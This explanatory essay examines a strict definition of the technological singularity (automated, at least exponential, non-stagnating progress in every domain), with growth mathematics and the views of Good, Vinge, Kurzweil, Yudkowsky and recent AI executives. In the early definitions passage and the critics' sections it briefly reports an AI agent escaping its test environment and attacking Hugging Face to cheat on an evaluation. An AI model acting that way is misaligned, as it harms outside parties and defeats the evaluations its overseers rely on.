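# Defining the singularity as automated progress in every domain that does not stagnate

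## What does the definition say, and which ideas about growth does it use?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology advances so fast that it transforms the world. In most accounts, artificial intelligence (AI) drives the change. *What are the differences between a singularity*, an explainer from the AI safety education group AISafety.info, points out that people have used the term inconsistently: some stress how sharply progress accelerates, others stress that machines improve themselves in a loop, and others stress that no one can know what comes afterwards.

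Under one strict definition, here called the all-domains definition, the singularity is the state in which progress in every domain is automated, is at least exponential, and does not stagnate. No canonical text states the definition in these words. It combines conditions from across futurist writing.

The definition requires progress to be automated, at least exponential, and free of stagnation in every domain. Progress is automated if it would continue at its pace without human research work. It is at least exponential if it grows by a constant percentage each year, or by a percentage that keeps rising. It does not stagnate if it never slows below some floor, which whoever uses the definition must specify. A domain is any field, such as battery storage or mathematics, in which someone can make progress and, in principle, measure it. The number that tracks progress in a domain is its progress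 measure. This might be the cost of storing a unit of energy for batteries, or the number of problems solved for mathematics.

People who agree on the facts can still disagree on whether a singularity has begun if they define it differently. In July 2026 an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of its test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face, to cheat on an evaluation. Within days OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the singularity had arrived. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the analyst Brian Jackson disagreed, because the AI had not set its own goals or shown that it could sustain itself. Under the all-domains definition Jackson's objection would matter little, because a machine with no goals of its own might still automate research. But the incident would not support Altman's claim either, because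 we can learn almost nothing about growth in drug discovery or batteries from one break-in.

### Levels, gains and growth rates

In everyday speech "exponential" often just means "very fast". In the definition it has its mathematical meaning, which depends on keeping three quantities apart.

Suppose a battery stores 200 watt-hours per kilogram in one year, 220 the next and 240 the year after. The level is the amount stored, now 240. The yearly gain is the difference from one year to the next, which is 20 both times. The growth rate is the gain divided by the level it started from, so it was first 10% and then about 9%. If the gain stays at 20, the battery will store 600 watt-hours per kilogram two decades after the first year, and the growth rate will be down to about 3%.

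It is correct to say either that this battery's progress is steady, based on the gain, or that it has slowed, because the growth rate has fallen by two thirds. The word "accelerating" is ambiguous in the same way, because a quantity that grows by 10% every year has a rising yearly gain but a constant growth rate. The all-domains definition uses the growth rate, at least in the exponential condition.

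Some measures of progress, such as costs and error rates, improve by falling. The same arithmetic works for these measures if one takes their reciprocals. For example, if the cost per unit halves every three years, the number of units per dollar doubles every three years.

### Four growth curves

The table follows four imaginary progress measures that all start at 1.

| Step | Linear | Exponential | Super-exponential | Hyperbolic |
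|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 24 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 120 | 3 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 720 | 6 |
| 6 | 7 | 64 | 5,040 | no finite value |

Linear growth adds the same amount at every step, here 1. Its growth rate falls with each step, from 100% at first to 50%, 33%, 25% and then 20%.

Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor at every step, here 2. The growth rate is constant, and every doubling takes the same time.

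Super-exponential growth has a growth rate that keeps rising and eventually passes any fixed level. The column multiplies by 2, then by 3, then by 4, and so on. Given enough time, such a curve overtakes every exponential. A growth rate that rises only for a while doesn't qualify. For example, if progress in a field speeds up from 2% a year to 30% and then stays there, its growth ends up exponential.

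Hyperbolic growth is the best-known kind of super-exponential growth, and it looks unimpressive for most of its course. The formula in the last column is 6 divided by the number of steps left before step 6. Its growth rates are 20%, 25%, 33%, 50% and 100%, which are the linear column's rates in reverse order. It is below even the linear column from step 1 to step 4, and the two are equal at step 5. Its value reaches 60 at step 5.9, close to the exponential, and 600 at step 5.99. At step 6 the formula divides by zero.

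"Exponential or faster" describes how the growth rate behaves over time, so a measure can satisfy it while its level is still low.

Between step 0 and step 1, the linear, exponential and super-exponential columns all go from 1 to 2, so nobody could tell them apart from that step alone. Real evidence often covers only one such interval. The payments company Stripe told investors in August 2026 that the singularity had begun on 1 January, and *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) reports that new sign-ups to Stripe's service had risen 50% in a year, its biggest jump ever. That jump could be the first step of an exponential or a single move to a higher plateau. An observer needs the growth rate over several intervals to distinguish the two.

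### Doubling times

A quantity that grows exponentially always takes the same time to double, so its doubling time is a convenient measure of how fast it grows. For an annual growth rate *g*, written as a decimal, the doubling time in years is ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*), where ln is the natural logarithm. The doubling time is about 35 years at 2% annual growth and about 2.6 years at 30%.

Both are exponential, but over a century the first multiplies a quantity by about 7 and the second by about 250 billion. Growth in computing has been closer to the second. In the sceptical essay *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Walsh (2016) reports that the number of transistors on a chip had doubled about every two years since 1975, and that computations per unit of energy had doubled about every 19 months since the 1950s. These doubling times correspond to growth of roughly 41% and 55%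 a year.

A field that improves by 0.1% a year is also growing exponentially, but it takes just under 700 years to double. Few people would call that a singularity. The exponential condition doesn't set a minimum growth rate, so any minimum has to come from the floor in the stagnation condition.

### What a singularity is in mathematics

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops being well behaved, for instance because it has no finite value there. Walsh's example is 1/(1 − *t*), where *t* is time. As *t* approaches 1, the denominator shrinks towards zero and the function grows without bound. A model has a finite-time singularity if one of its quantities becomes infinite at a definite date.

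Doubling times show how a curve can grow to infinity in a finite time. In the hyperbolic column, the value goes from 1 to 2 in 3 steps, from 2 to 4 in 1.5 steps, and from 4 to 8 in 0.75 steps. Each doubling takes half as long as the previous one, and the series 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … adds up to 6, so the value doubles infinitely many times before step 6.

An exponential cannot become infinite in finite time, because its doubling time is fixed. Only a finite number of doublings fit in before any given date, and doubling a finite number finitely many times gives a finite number. The result may be extremely large, but 2<sup>*t*</sup> has a finite value and a finite slope at every *t*. Walsh observes that many proponents of a technological singularity argue only for exponential growth, and concludes that they are not predicting a singularity in the mathematical sense.

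An exponential curve also has no point that marks a special date. On a chart it seems to bend and then shoot upward, but the position of the bend depends on the scale. Redrawing the doubling column with a vertical axis that runs to higher values moves the bend to a later step. The all-domains definition therefore describes a state that might last for a long time, and its growth condition does not set a starting date. If there is one, it has to come from another condition, most plausibly automation.

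Growth faster than exponential does not guarantee a singularity either. The super-exponential column in the table is finite at every step, since each step multiplies one finite number by another. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical paper on AI systems that build better AI systems, describes this class of faster-than-exponential but always finite growth as neglected. One of its examples is double-exponential growth, in which the exponent grows exponentially. It eventually exceeds any ordinary exponential but never reaches infinity.

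"At least exponential" thus covers curves with or without a finite-time singularity. The definition uses the word "singularity" as a metaphor.

The classic finite-time singularity concerns population. In *Doomsday*, a 1960 paper in *Science*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve to estimates of world population over the previous two thousand years and found that it went to infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. According to Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, the curve implies doubling times of about 30 years in 1960, five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025. These closely follow the halving rule, by which the doubling time is half the time remaining. In 1960, for example, 66 years remained, so the rule gives 33.

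The formula matched the real population only until the 1990s. The exact day was a joke. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that it was von Foerster's birthday and that the paper's margin of error was five and a half years either way. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, reads the paper's discussion as proposing that social, biological or ecological limits would bring the population under control before it became infinite.

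People who now build such models for AI tend to treat the end date the same way. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* says that probably no one in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. The date means that something missing from the model must take over before then, much as physicists treat a singularity in their equations as a sign that a theory has reached its limit. A hyperbola may still best describe the years before that happens, as it did world population for about three decades after 1960.

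### How the word came to technology

The word "singularity" came to technology through an obituary. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958), the mathematician Stanisław Ulam paid tribute to his friend, who had helped to found game theory and had worked on the theory of computing before he died in February 1957. Ulam wrote that one of their conversations had centred on the ever faster progress of technology and on changes in how people live. These trends made humanity seem to be nearing "some essential singularity", after which life could not go on in its familiar form.

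Ulam described the conversation only in that one sentence and did not say when it took place. He put von Neumann's words in quotation marks in the preceding sentence but not in this one, so the wording may be Ulam's own.

"Essential singularity" is also a technical term, which both men would have known. The function 1/(1 − *t*) goes to infinity as *t* approaches 1. Near an essential singularity, however, a function of complex numbers has no limit, finite or infinite, and comes arbitrarily close to every possible value. That would suit a future about which we can predict nothing. Ulam did not indicate whether either of them meant the term technically, and the sentence makes sense without that reading.

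Ulam's sentence contains at most a loose version of one of the four conditions in the all-domains definition, accelerating progress. It gives no growth rate and doesn't mention machines doing the research. Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction author who did more than anyone to popularise the term in the 1990s, noticed the second omission in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*. He took von Neumann to be thinking of normal progress. For Vinge, the essence of the singularity was creating intellects greater than human ones, and without them the world would get only "a glut of technical riches".

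## How have futurists and AI developers defined the singularity?

The British statistician I. J. Good had already proposed that a machine cleverer than people could take over the work of improving machines, an idea Vinge found missing from von Neumann's remark. Vinge called this a singularity, a term Good never used for it, and stressed how little anyone could know about what came next. The inventor Ray Kurzweil then made the word famous by linking it to growth curves, which he thought let us forecast a good deal.

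### Good's intelligence explosion

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good reasoned that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

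The argument uses only one of the many activities that the definition covers, designing machines. A machine that was superhuman at this could start the loop even if it were mediocre at everything else. Beating everyone at chess, translation and poetry would not be enough if the machine could not design other machines.

Good also answered two objections. The scientist B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with human intelligence, since it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine, they could probably reach ultraintelligence for double the cost. The second objection came from a science fiction story in which a machine refused to design a better one because it did not want to lose its job. Good thought that such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring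 new equipment.

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) had described the route more concretely. Engineers would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would cost many times more, and one with the latent intelligence of a baby Newton would cost slightly more than that. They would educate the baby Newton machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine. Good expected medicine and other pressing fields to make "giant strides every month" from then on, and he guessed that this would happen in 1978.

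By 1965 Good was more cautious, saying only that an ultraintelligent machine would probably be built within the twentieth century. organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s* includes his forecast that the intelligence explosion would transform society "in an unimaginable way".

### Vinge's event horizon

Vinge first spoke of a "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982, and he wrote about it in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. He expected people to soon create intelligences greater than their own. In the passage reprinted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he wrote that the change that followed would be as impenetrable as the "knotted space-time" inside a black hole, which nobody outside can see into because light cannot escape.

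Vinge was interested in the singularity partly because it made his work as a novelist harder. He complained that anyone who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead had to include a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible, presumably because the war would set technology back. He explained why the future would be hard to foresee most clearly in a 2001 interview, which the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes. Once the creative impetus no longer comes from us, he said, what happens is "in some sense unknowable".

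The fullest statement is Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay that also circulates as *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*. He gave four routes to greater-than-human intelligence:

- Engineers might build computers that are awake and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network, together with its users, might "wake up" as a superhuman entity.
- Links between people and computers might become so close that we could reasonably call the users superhuman.
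- Biologists might find ways to improve the human brain.

Vinge thought any of these would speed up progress because better minds would be driving it, and he saw no reason why they would not make still better minds in even less time. He compared this to evolution. Animals adapt no faster than natural selection allows, because each variation has to be tried out in the world. Humans can try out variations in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought minds that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would be as far from us as we are from the lower animals.

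Vinge defined the singularity as a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, but said he had only analogies for what would follow.

How unpredictable the future would be depends on what the new minds are like, and Vinge distinguished two kinds. A "weakly superhuman" mind is roughly a human mind that runs very fast, so people could presumably follow its reasoning if they had enough time. "Strong superhumanity" would be different in kind. Vinge illustrated the difference by asking whether a dog's mind, sped up to live through a thousand years, would ever reach a human insight. The argument that nobody can predict the future depends mainly on strong superhumanity.

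### Kurzweil's accelerating change

In Kurzweil's version, the singularity results from causes already at work. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that evolution, first biological and then technological, accelerates because each stage builds on the methods that the last one produced. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people also spend more on improving it, which speeds progress further. He concluded that technology advances "(at least) exponentially" and has done so for as long as it has existed.

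Kurzweil's main evidence came from computing. He plotted the speed per dollar of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, and found that it doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by 2001. Integrated circuits were the fifth technology to follow this trend, after mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. Kurzweil accepted that every approach, or "paradigm", exhausts its potential. He expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and another paradigm to take over.

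He also estimated that the overall pace of technical change doubles every decade. His best-known claim, that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000, comes from this estimate. The total is about 20,000 if each decade is counted entirely at the pace it reaches by its end: 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years. If the pace rises smoothly, the total is closer to 15,000. A pace that doubles every decade rises by only about 7% a year, so the total is striking largely because it adds up a century of progress.

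Kurzweil called the singularity "a rupture in the fabric of human history". In *The Six Epochs* (The Kurzweil Library, 2005), the first chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he described it as a future period in which technological change is so fast, and its effects so deep, that it transforms human life irreversibly. He wrote that the growth curve looks vertical only to people who have not enhanced their brains with technology, because growth rates stay finite and the curve has no mathematical break. Anyone whose thinking sped up along with the machines might see no rupture, so Kurzweil's singularity depends partly on the observer.

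Superhuman minds do appear in Kurzweil's account, but late. He asked how progress could keep speeding up once people can no longer think fast enough to follow it. He answered by imagining a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent and a thousand times faster than today's. A year would be like a millennium to them, and they would spend some of it making themselves more intelligent still. This is Good's loop of self-improvement, but Kurzweil reaches it through people who merge with their technology.

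Kurzweil is also much more confident than Vinge about what lies ahead. He recalled that in the 1980s he had found it hard to see past the arrival of machines more intelligent than humans. By 2001, he thought people were capable of enough abstraction to say meaningful things about life after that point. In a 2005 chapter, he predicted that computers would pass the Turing test, which requires a machine to be indistinguishable from a human in intelligence, by the end of the 2020s. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, he expects humans and computers to essentially merge in 2045.

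### Three schools that conflict

In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, complained that people were mashing different ideas about the singularity together into "Singularity paste". His essay that year for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute separates three schools of thought, each with a modest core claim and a strong claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
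|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. | Change follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so we can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive. |
| Event horizon | Minds smarter than ours will make a future that differs in kind from the present. | Predicting such minds takes a mind at least as smart, so the future after they appear is absolutely unpredictable. |
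| Intelligence explosion | Intelligence produces technology, so technology that improves intelligence closes a feedback loop. | The loop runs like a nuclear chain reaction and soon produces minds vastly more powerful than human ones. |

He placed Kurzweil and the futurist John Smart in the first school, Vinge in the second, and Good and himself in the third.

The core claims support one another. Faster technology brings smarter minds sooner, and smarter minds make technology faster and the future stranger. But Yudkowsky thinks the strong claims tend to contradict each other. He gives the example of someone who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, to 2099. If AI smarter than humans arrives before then, that person is predicting the decisions of minds smarter than their own, which is impossible under the strong event horizon claim. They are also assuming that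 these minds will improve chips at the same pace as human engineers did. Under the strong intelligence explosion claim, progress would be much faster because the designers would think at the speed of transistors instead of neurons.

The event horizon and intelligence explosion claims conflict, though Yudkowsky does not spell out how. The strong intelligence explosion claim is that a rapid ascent will follow the appearance of smarter minds. Nobody could know this if the period after their appearance were absolutely unpredictable.

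The strong event horizon claim looks like the weakest of the three, because people can often foresee the outcome of a process without foreseeing its steps. The claim's supporting example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Predicting Deep Blue's moves requires playing as well as Deep Blue, but a spectator who barely knows the rules can predict that they would lose to it.

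The all-domains definition allows for either a smooth curve or an explosion, since "at least exponential" covers both. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the future is absolutely unpredictable, because saying that progress will not stagnate is a forecast about a world that superhuman minds may be running.

An old list of frequently asked questions from the Extropians, a futurist movement, defined the singularity as the time when technology develops fastest, just before it starts to slow down. Yudkowsky also objected that this definition gave no reason to expect such a moment and that nothing followed from it. His objection applies to the all-domains definition too, which gives no reason to think that its conditions will ever hold. The Extropians' definition shows how widely usage has varied, because it requires a slowdown to follow the singularity.

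Nikola Danaylov, who writes the *Singularity Weblog*, classifies Vinge differently. His *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity* (2012) puts Vinge equally in the intelligence explosion and event horizon schools. Vinge's own essay supports this, since he first called superhuman intellects the essence of the singularity and later called the "intellectual runaway" its essence.

### A search for common ground

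Amnon Eden of the Sapience Project, a London think tank, examined whether rival accounts of the singularity have anything in common. In 2013, he and several co-authors had published a definition that did not mention superintelligence because they thought the rest of the definition implied it. Eden (2016) included it explicitly in *The Singularity Controversy*, concluding that all careful accounts of a singularity by the middle of this century combine acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence.

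Eden uses "acceleration" to mean the growth of some quantity and "discontinuity" to mean a turning point in human history. "Superintelligence" means minds so far beyond ours that measures such as IQ no longer make sense for them.

The agreement depends on using the terms loosely. Eden's discontinuity may take a few hours or several decades. His acceleration may be in intelligence, computing power per dollar, economic output, or the energy that flows through each gram of a system, so two people could both accept "acceleration" and expect different things to grow. Kurzweil's account includes a discontinuity only because the discontinuity need not be mathematical.

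Eden also describes the physicist Eric Chaisson, who accepts only two of the three. Chaisson agrees that complexity has grown ever faster, from galaxies to living things to aeroplanes, and that superhuman intelligence may be the next step. But he sees no discontinuity, because on a cosmic scale that step need not be more important than earlier ones. Eden treats Chaisson as a powerful critic of the singularity, though one could as easily read him as predicting a singularity without considering it exceptional.

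Eden thought a different ambiguity did more damage to the debate. Some writers use "singularity" to mean that machines will become superintelligent, which they often present as a threat to human existence. Others mean that humans will become superintelligent by merging with technology, which they usually present as a triumph. Eden's three characteristics fit both versions. Automation seems to fit only the machine version, because enhanced people might still be doing the research in the human one.

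Eden's formula therefore matches the all-domains definition poorly. Both include acceleration, but Eden requires it in only one quantity and does not require it to last. The all-domains definition does not require superintelligence or a break in history.

### The closest matches to the all-domains definition

The definition from John Smart, who chaired the Institute for Accelerating Change, comes closest to this one on automation. In the passage Danaylov quotes, Smart expects the ever-increasing rate of technological change to undergo a "permanent and irreversible developmental phase change". Technology would then become "fully autonomous in its self-development", or surpass humans in mental complexity, or improve itself so fast that the improvement seems instantaneous to us. Smart expects that if only one of these happened at first, the others would soon follow. He estimates that the change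 is 20 to 140 years away, depending on which expert one believes.

Full autonomy in self-development is close to the definition's automated progress, since a fully autonomous technology would not need human researchers. The transition is "permanent" in that technology would not go back to depending on people, but an autonomous technology could still improve by only half a percent a year. Smart also describes technological change as a whole, so rapid progress in computing could obscure a lack of progress in another field, such as materials.

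Good came closest to describing progress in every domain. In 1962 he wrote of an "explosive" development in "all sciences and arts", and explained in a note that "explosive" meant far faster than has ever occurred before in any science. But he was considering what would happen if machine intelligence had a ceiling. In that case, he thought the main hope of such a development lay in specially bred men and women. He considered it "odds on" that there was no ceiling, in which case human scientists "might have to take a back seat" to machines.

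An editor of the volume added a note to Good's essay that may be one of the earliest objections to the word "all". The editor suggested that some scientific problems, such as those in psychical research, might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to make appreciable progress on them. The editor also objected to full automation, suggesting that humans might keep an advantage in some hard fields because they can get clues from experiences that nobody can translate into machine language.

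Kurzweil's work contains most of the rest of the definition. His phrase "(at least) exponentially" is almost word for word the growth condition. He applied it to technologies from electronic to biological, and in 2005 also to the amount of human knowledge and the size of the economy. He also argued that progress need not stagnate when one approach runs out, because a new paradigm replaces it. But he thinks all this has been true for as long as technology has existed, with humans doing the research. If he is right, the world of 1900 already met the growth condition, and only automation could mark the start of a singularity.

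Vinge connected automation to stagnation by asking what people would see if the singularity never came. He imagined that computer hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design work needed for further improvement. This would leave some very powerful machines, a golden age, and "an end of progress". Vinge was discussing only hardware, but his reasoning applies to other domains too. As a technology advances, each step takes more work, until people cannot do it without automation.

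Smart's autonomy and Kurzweil's curves together come very close to the all-domains definition, but neither passage includes its most demanding requirement, that each domain qualify separately. Some writers have wanted a narrower definition. Michael Anissimov, whom Danaylov also quotes, insisted that the original idea was greater-than-human intelligence speeding up progress, and expressly excluded life extension, biotechnology, nanotechnology and flying cars.

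The word "singularity" still has broad and narrow uses. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, a guide from a futurist publisher, says the training organisation Singularity University uses it for the disruption that follows when an exponentially improving technology overtakes an older one, as digital photography did with film. Singularities in this sense are fairly common, and several have already happened. The guide contrasts this usage with Kurzweil's, in which every aspect of human life changes at once.

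### The singularity as current news

By 2026, the leaders of AI companies were applying the word "singularity" to the present. In August, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reported that Elon Musk had been doing so since January. He repeated the claim that summer because, he said, AI is "already superhuman at many things". This implies a definition based on ability, like Good's, but with a much lower standard, since Good required a machine to surpass people at all intellectual activities. "Many" is also hard to use as a threshold, because calculators and chess programs were superhuman at something decades ago.

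Altman also did not define the term when he announced in July that we are now "in the singularity", but he had written about it a year earlier. In *The Gentle Singularity*, as Quiroz-Gutierrez summarises it, he argued that the transformation would be gradual, with each new AI ability coming to seem routine. When it began, people would still be in control and daily life would feel normal. This view is closest to accelerating change. It makes the claim that we are "in" a singularity easy to defend but hard to test, because a process that feels normal to the people living through it has no obvious start date.

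Quiroz-Gutierrez contrasts this definition with Kurzweil's, which he describes as an unmistakable break after which nobody can predict technological progress. But the idea that progress becomes unpredictable is Vinge's, and Kurzweil has been forecasting what comes after the break for 25 years.

Demis Hassabis, who founded Google DeepMind, spoke more carefully of "standing in the foothills of the singularity". He seems to mean that it has begun, but that progress will speed up and most of it is still ahead. Axios also reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, avoids the word and prefers "the AI exponential". He thereby commits to a type of growth but leaves open whether anything breaks, wakes up or becomes unknowable.

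The Axios reporters defined the singularity as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution, which is the intelligence explosion. They judged that this process was only partly in place, because AI was helping to build more powerful AI but humans still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure. By this definition, the singularity had only begun to arrive, although the same article included the claim that it already had.

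Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, defined the singularity as the period in which technological and scientific progress outpaces the rate at which humans can "parse out and make sense of it". He gave this definition in a 2026 speech at the International Monetary Fund, where he said the singularity was in its early stages, and repeated it in his newsletter (Clark, *Import AI 480*). In May of that year, he had published an Oxford lecture on the success of AI together with a short story that imagined a positive singularity (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 458*).

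Clark's example was a mathematical proof. The start-up Physical Superintelligence had used a research system running on an unreleased Anthropic model to work on a conjecture by Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis about when quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones. The conjecture had been open since 2008, and the system completed a proof on the third day. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, verified it. The system then improved the result twice. Clark saw this as an early example of a world in which mostly automated researchers extend knowledge and humans then have to work out what the results mean.

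Clark's definition compares how fast research produces results with how fast people understand them. It does not require exponential growth. If AI systems produced 100 important results every year and people could understand only 80, the backlog would grow by 20 a year even though progress had not sped up. The definition does not strictly require automation either, which appears only in his example. People could also end Clark's singularity without slowing research, by getting better at understanding the results, perhaps with the help of AI.

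The definition is closest to Vinge's event horizon, beyond which he thought we could not foresee what superhuman minds would do. Clark is concerned instead that we cannot keep up with what they have already done. For example, mathematicians can be certain that a computer-checked proof is correct long before any of them understands it.

### Whether the word has a precise meaning

The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus replied to the executives in Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*. His first complaint was that, as far as he knew, none of them had said what they meant. He therefore tried several definitions in turn, and concluded that the world met none of them:

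- If the singularity is an age of abundance, it has not come.
- If it means technological growth beyond human control, we can still switch the machines off, and a person at OpenAI had started the test that led to the Hugging Face attack.
- If it means people becoming much smarter by merging with AI through brain interfaces, as Kurzweil told *Time* magazine, that has not happened either.
- If it means a future we can no longer peer into, Marcus does not think we have reached that point.

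To judge whether AI had met Good's definition, Marcus used a list of ten tasks from a bet he had made 18 months earlier. An AI as good as the best humans should manage all ten, and by his count current systems could do at most two. The test is fair to Good, who required superiority in everything. A result such as the Aaronson–Ambainis proof would not change Marcus's conclusion, because mathematics is only one of many abilities Good's definition requires. As noted above, however, a machine that was good enough at designing machines could start Good's explosion before it met his full definition, and ten tasks chosen to cover a wide range of abilities would not show whether a machine had reached that point.

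Marcus's argument is strongest as a demand for definitions. None of his tests measures growth rates or how much research people still do, so they could not be used to determine whether the all-domains definition was met.

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney wrote in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI* (2026) that the term "has a precise meaning", which Vinge gave it in 1993. They summarize it as the point at which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence and begins to improve itself, setting off an acceleration too rapid for humans to predict or control. They argue that today's AI meets neither condition, since it cannot make itself smarter and does not surpass humans in any general sense.

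Vinge's essay describes the singularity somewhat differently. Only one of his four routes to superhuman intelligence is a standalone superhuman computer. Two involve enhancing humans, and he thought that amplifying human intelligence was probably a much easier way to reach superhumanity than pure AI. He expected the new minds to create still more intelligent ones, but he described this as a likely consequence. He introduced the word "singularity" in a sentence about old models failing and a new reality taking over, without mentioning machines or self-improvement.

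Riemer and Peter point out that a language model cannot change its own internal settings while it runs, and that the model which broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing so. But Good and Vinge both described minds that build better minds, which a machine can do without altering itself. Riemer and Peter's stronger point is that humans still start every round of training and engineering in which AI takes part. This agrees with what Axios reported, and it is evidence that the definitions requiring a closed loop have not been met.

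One could still adopt their summary as a stipulated definition, and it would be clearer than anything Musk or Altman offered. But it is wrong as a report of how people use the word, because Kurzweil's version, Clark's and Vinge's own all differ from it. It is also hard to reconcile with their denial that humans and machines are climbing a single ladder of intelligence. They say that the question of which is more intelligent "does not compute". In that case, nobody could ever establish that machine intelligence had exceeded human intelligence, and Altman's claim would be meaningless on their definition rather than false.

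## What would the definition count as a singularity, and what would it leave out?

The vaguest condition in the all-domains definition is that progress does not stagnate. If *P* is a domain's progress measure, recorded once a year, always positive, and higher when the field has advanced further, then "*P* does not stagnate" could mean at least four things, listed here from weak to strong.

| Reading | What *P* must do | A curve that passes but fails the next reading |
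|---|---|---|
| Always rising | Be higher every year than the year before | 1 − e<sup>−*t*</sup> |
| Fixed gain | Rise by at least a fixed amount every year | 200, 220, 240, 260, … |
| Fixed rate | Grow by at least a fixed percentage every year | 1, 2, 4, 8, … |
| Rising rate | Grow by a higher percentage every year than the year before | none, as this is the strongest |

Each reading implies the one above it. If the growth rate starts at a positive level and only rises, it stays at or above that level, so *P* also meets the fixed-rate reading. If *P* starts at 200 and grows by at least 5% a year, it never drops below 200, so it gains at least 10 every year. Anything that gains at least 10 every year is always rising.

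The condition "always rising" is too weak to be useful. The curve 1 − e<sup>−*t*</sup>, with *t* in years, rises forever but never passes 1. It reaches 0.632 after one year, 0.865 after two, 0.950 after three and 0.99995 after ten. A technology that followed this curve would improve every year, but it would never become 60% better than it was after the first year.

The same shape appears in economics. *The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones, 2022) models a world in which the growth rate of knowledge is proportional to the population, which shrinks by a fixed percentage each year. The logarithm of knowledge then follows a rescaled version of 1 − e<sup>−*t*</sup>. If income per person grows by 1% a year at first and the population falls by 1% a year, income per person rises forever but never exceeds 2.7 times its starting level. When Jones also assumes that ideas get harder to find, the total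 gain is only 60% to 90%. He calls both outcomes stagnation, although knowledge never stops growing in either.

It is less clear what to call growth that is slower than exponential but has no ceiling. In *When economic growth is less than exponential*, Groth, Koch and Steger (2009) object to the habit of treating all such growth as stagnation. They describe it with one formula, *P*(*t*) = *P*<sub>0</sub>(1 + *αβt*)<sup>1/*β*</sup>, where *α* is the initial growth rate and *β* measures how quickly that rate fades. Growth becomes exponential as *β* approaches 0, adds a constant amount each year when *β* is 1, and disappears as *β* approaches infinity. When *β* is above 1, the yearly gain keeps shrinking, but *P* still eventually passes every level.

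They fitted the formula to incomes per person after the Second World War and found a *β* of 0.17 for Britain and 1.43 for Germany, where growth started at 12.4% in 1951. On those numbers German income rises almost fivefold in fifty years while the yearly gain shrinks the whole time. It would fail the fixed-gain reading in the long run, but calling it stagnation seems perverse. (The same data might also show a country settling down to exponential growth, as Groth and colleagues acknowledge.)

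The all-domains definition avoids this dispute because it separately requires growth to be at least exponential. A constant or rising growth rate always satisfies the fixed-rate reading, so the two weaker readings add no further requirement. The rising-rate reading is too strict, since it would exclude plain exponential growth, which the definition allows.

A rising growth rate doesn't guarantee super-exponential growth, since the rate could keep rising from 1% towards 2% without ever passing 2%. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) rules this out by requiring the growth rate to rise at a sustained proportional rate.

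That leaves the fixed-rate reading as the best fit, with a floor and a length of time for which the floor must hold.

### Which domains, and for how long?

"Every domain" might refer to a fixed list, an open-ended list or a weighted average. With a fixed list, it makes no difference whether each domain has its own minimum growth rate or all of them share one. If three domains always grow by at least 5%, 2% and 0.5% a year, then all three always grow by at least 0.5%. The same holds for any finite list, because the smallest of finitely many positive numbers is still positive.

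If the list of domains has no end, each domain can have a positive floor on its growth rate without there being one positive floor for all of them. Suppose the first domain grows by 1% a year, the second by 1/2%, the third by 1/3%, and so on. The first doubles in about 70 years and the hundredth in about 6,900. Each grows exponentially and has its own positive floor. But if the proposed floor for all of them is 0.001%, the 1,001st domain is below it, and any other positive floor fails in the same way.

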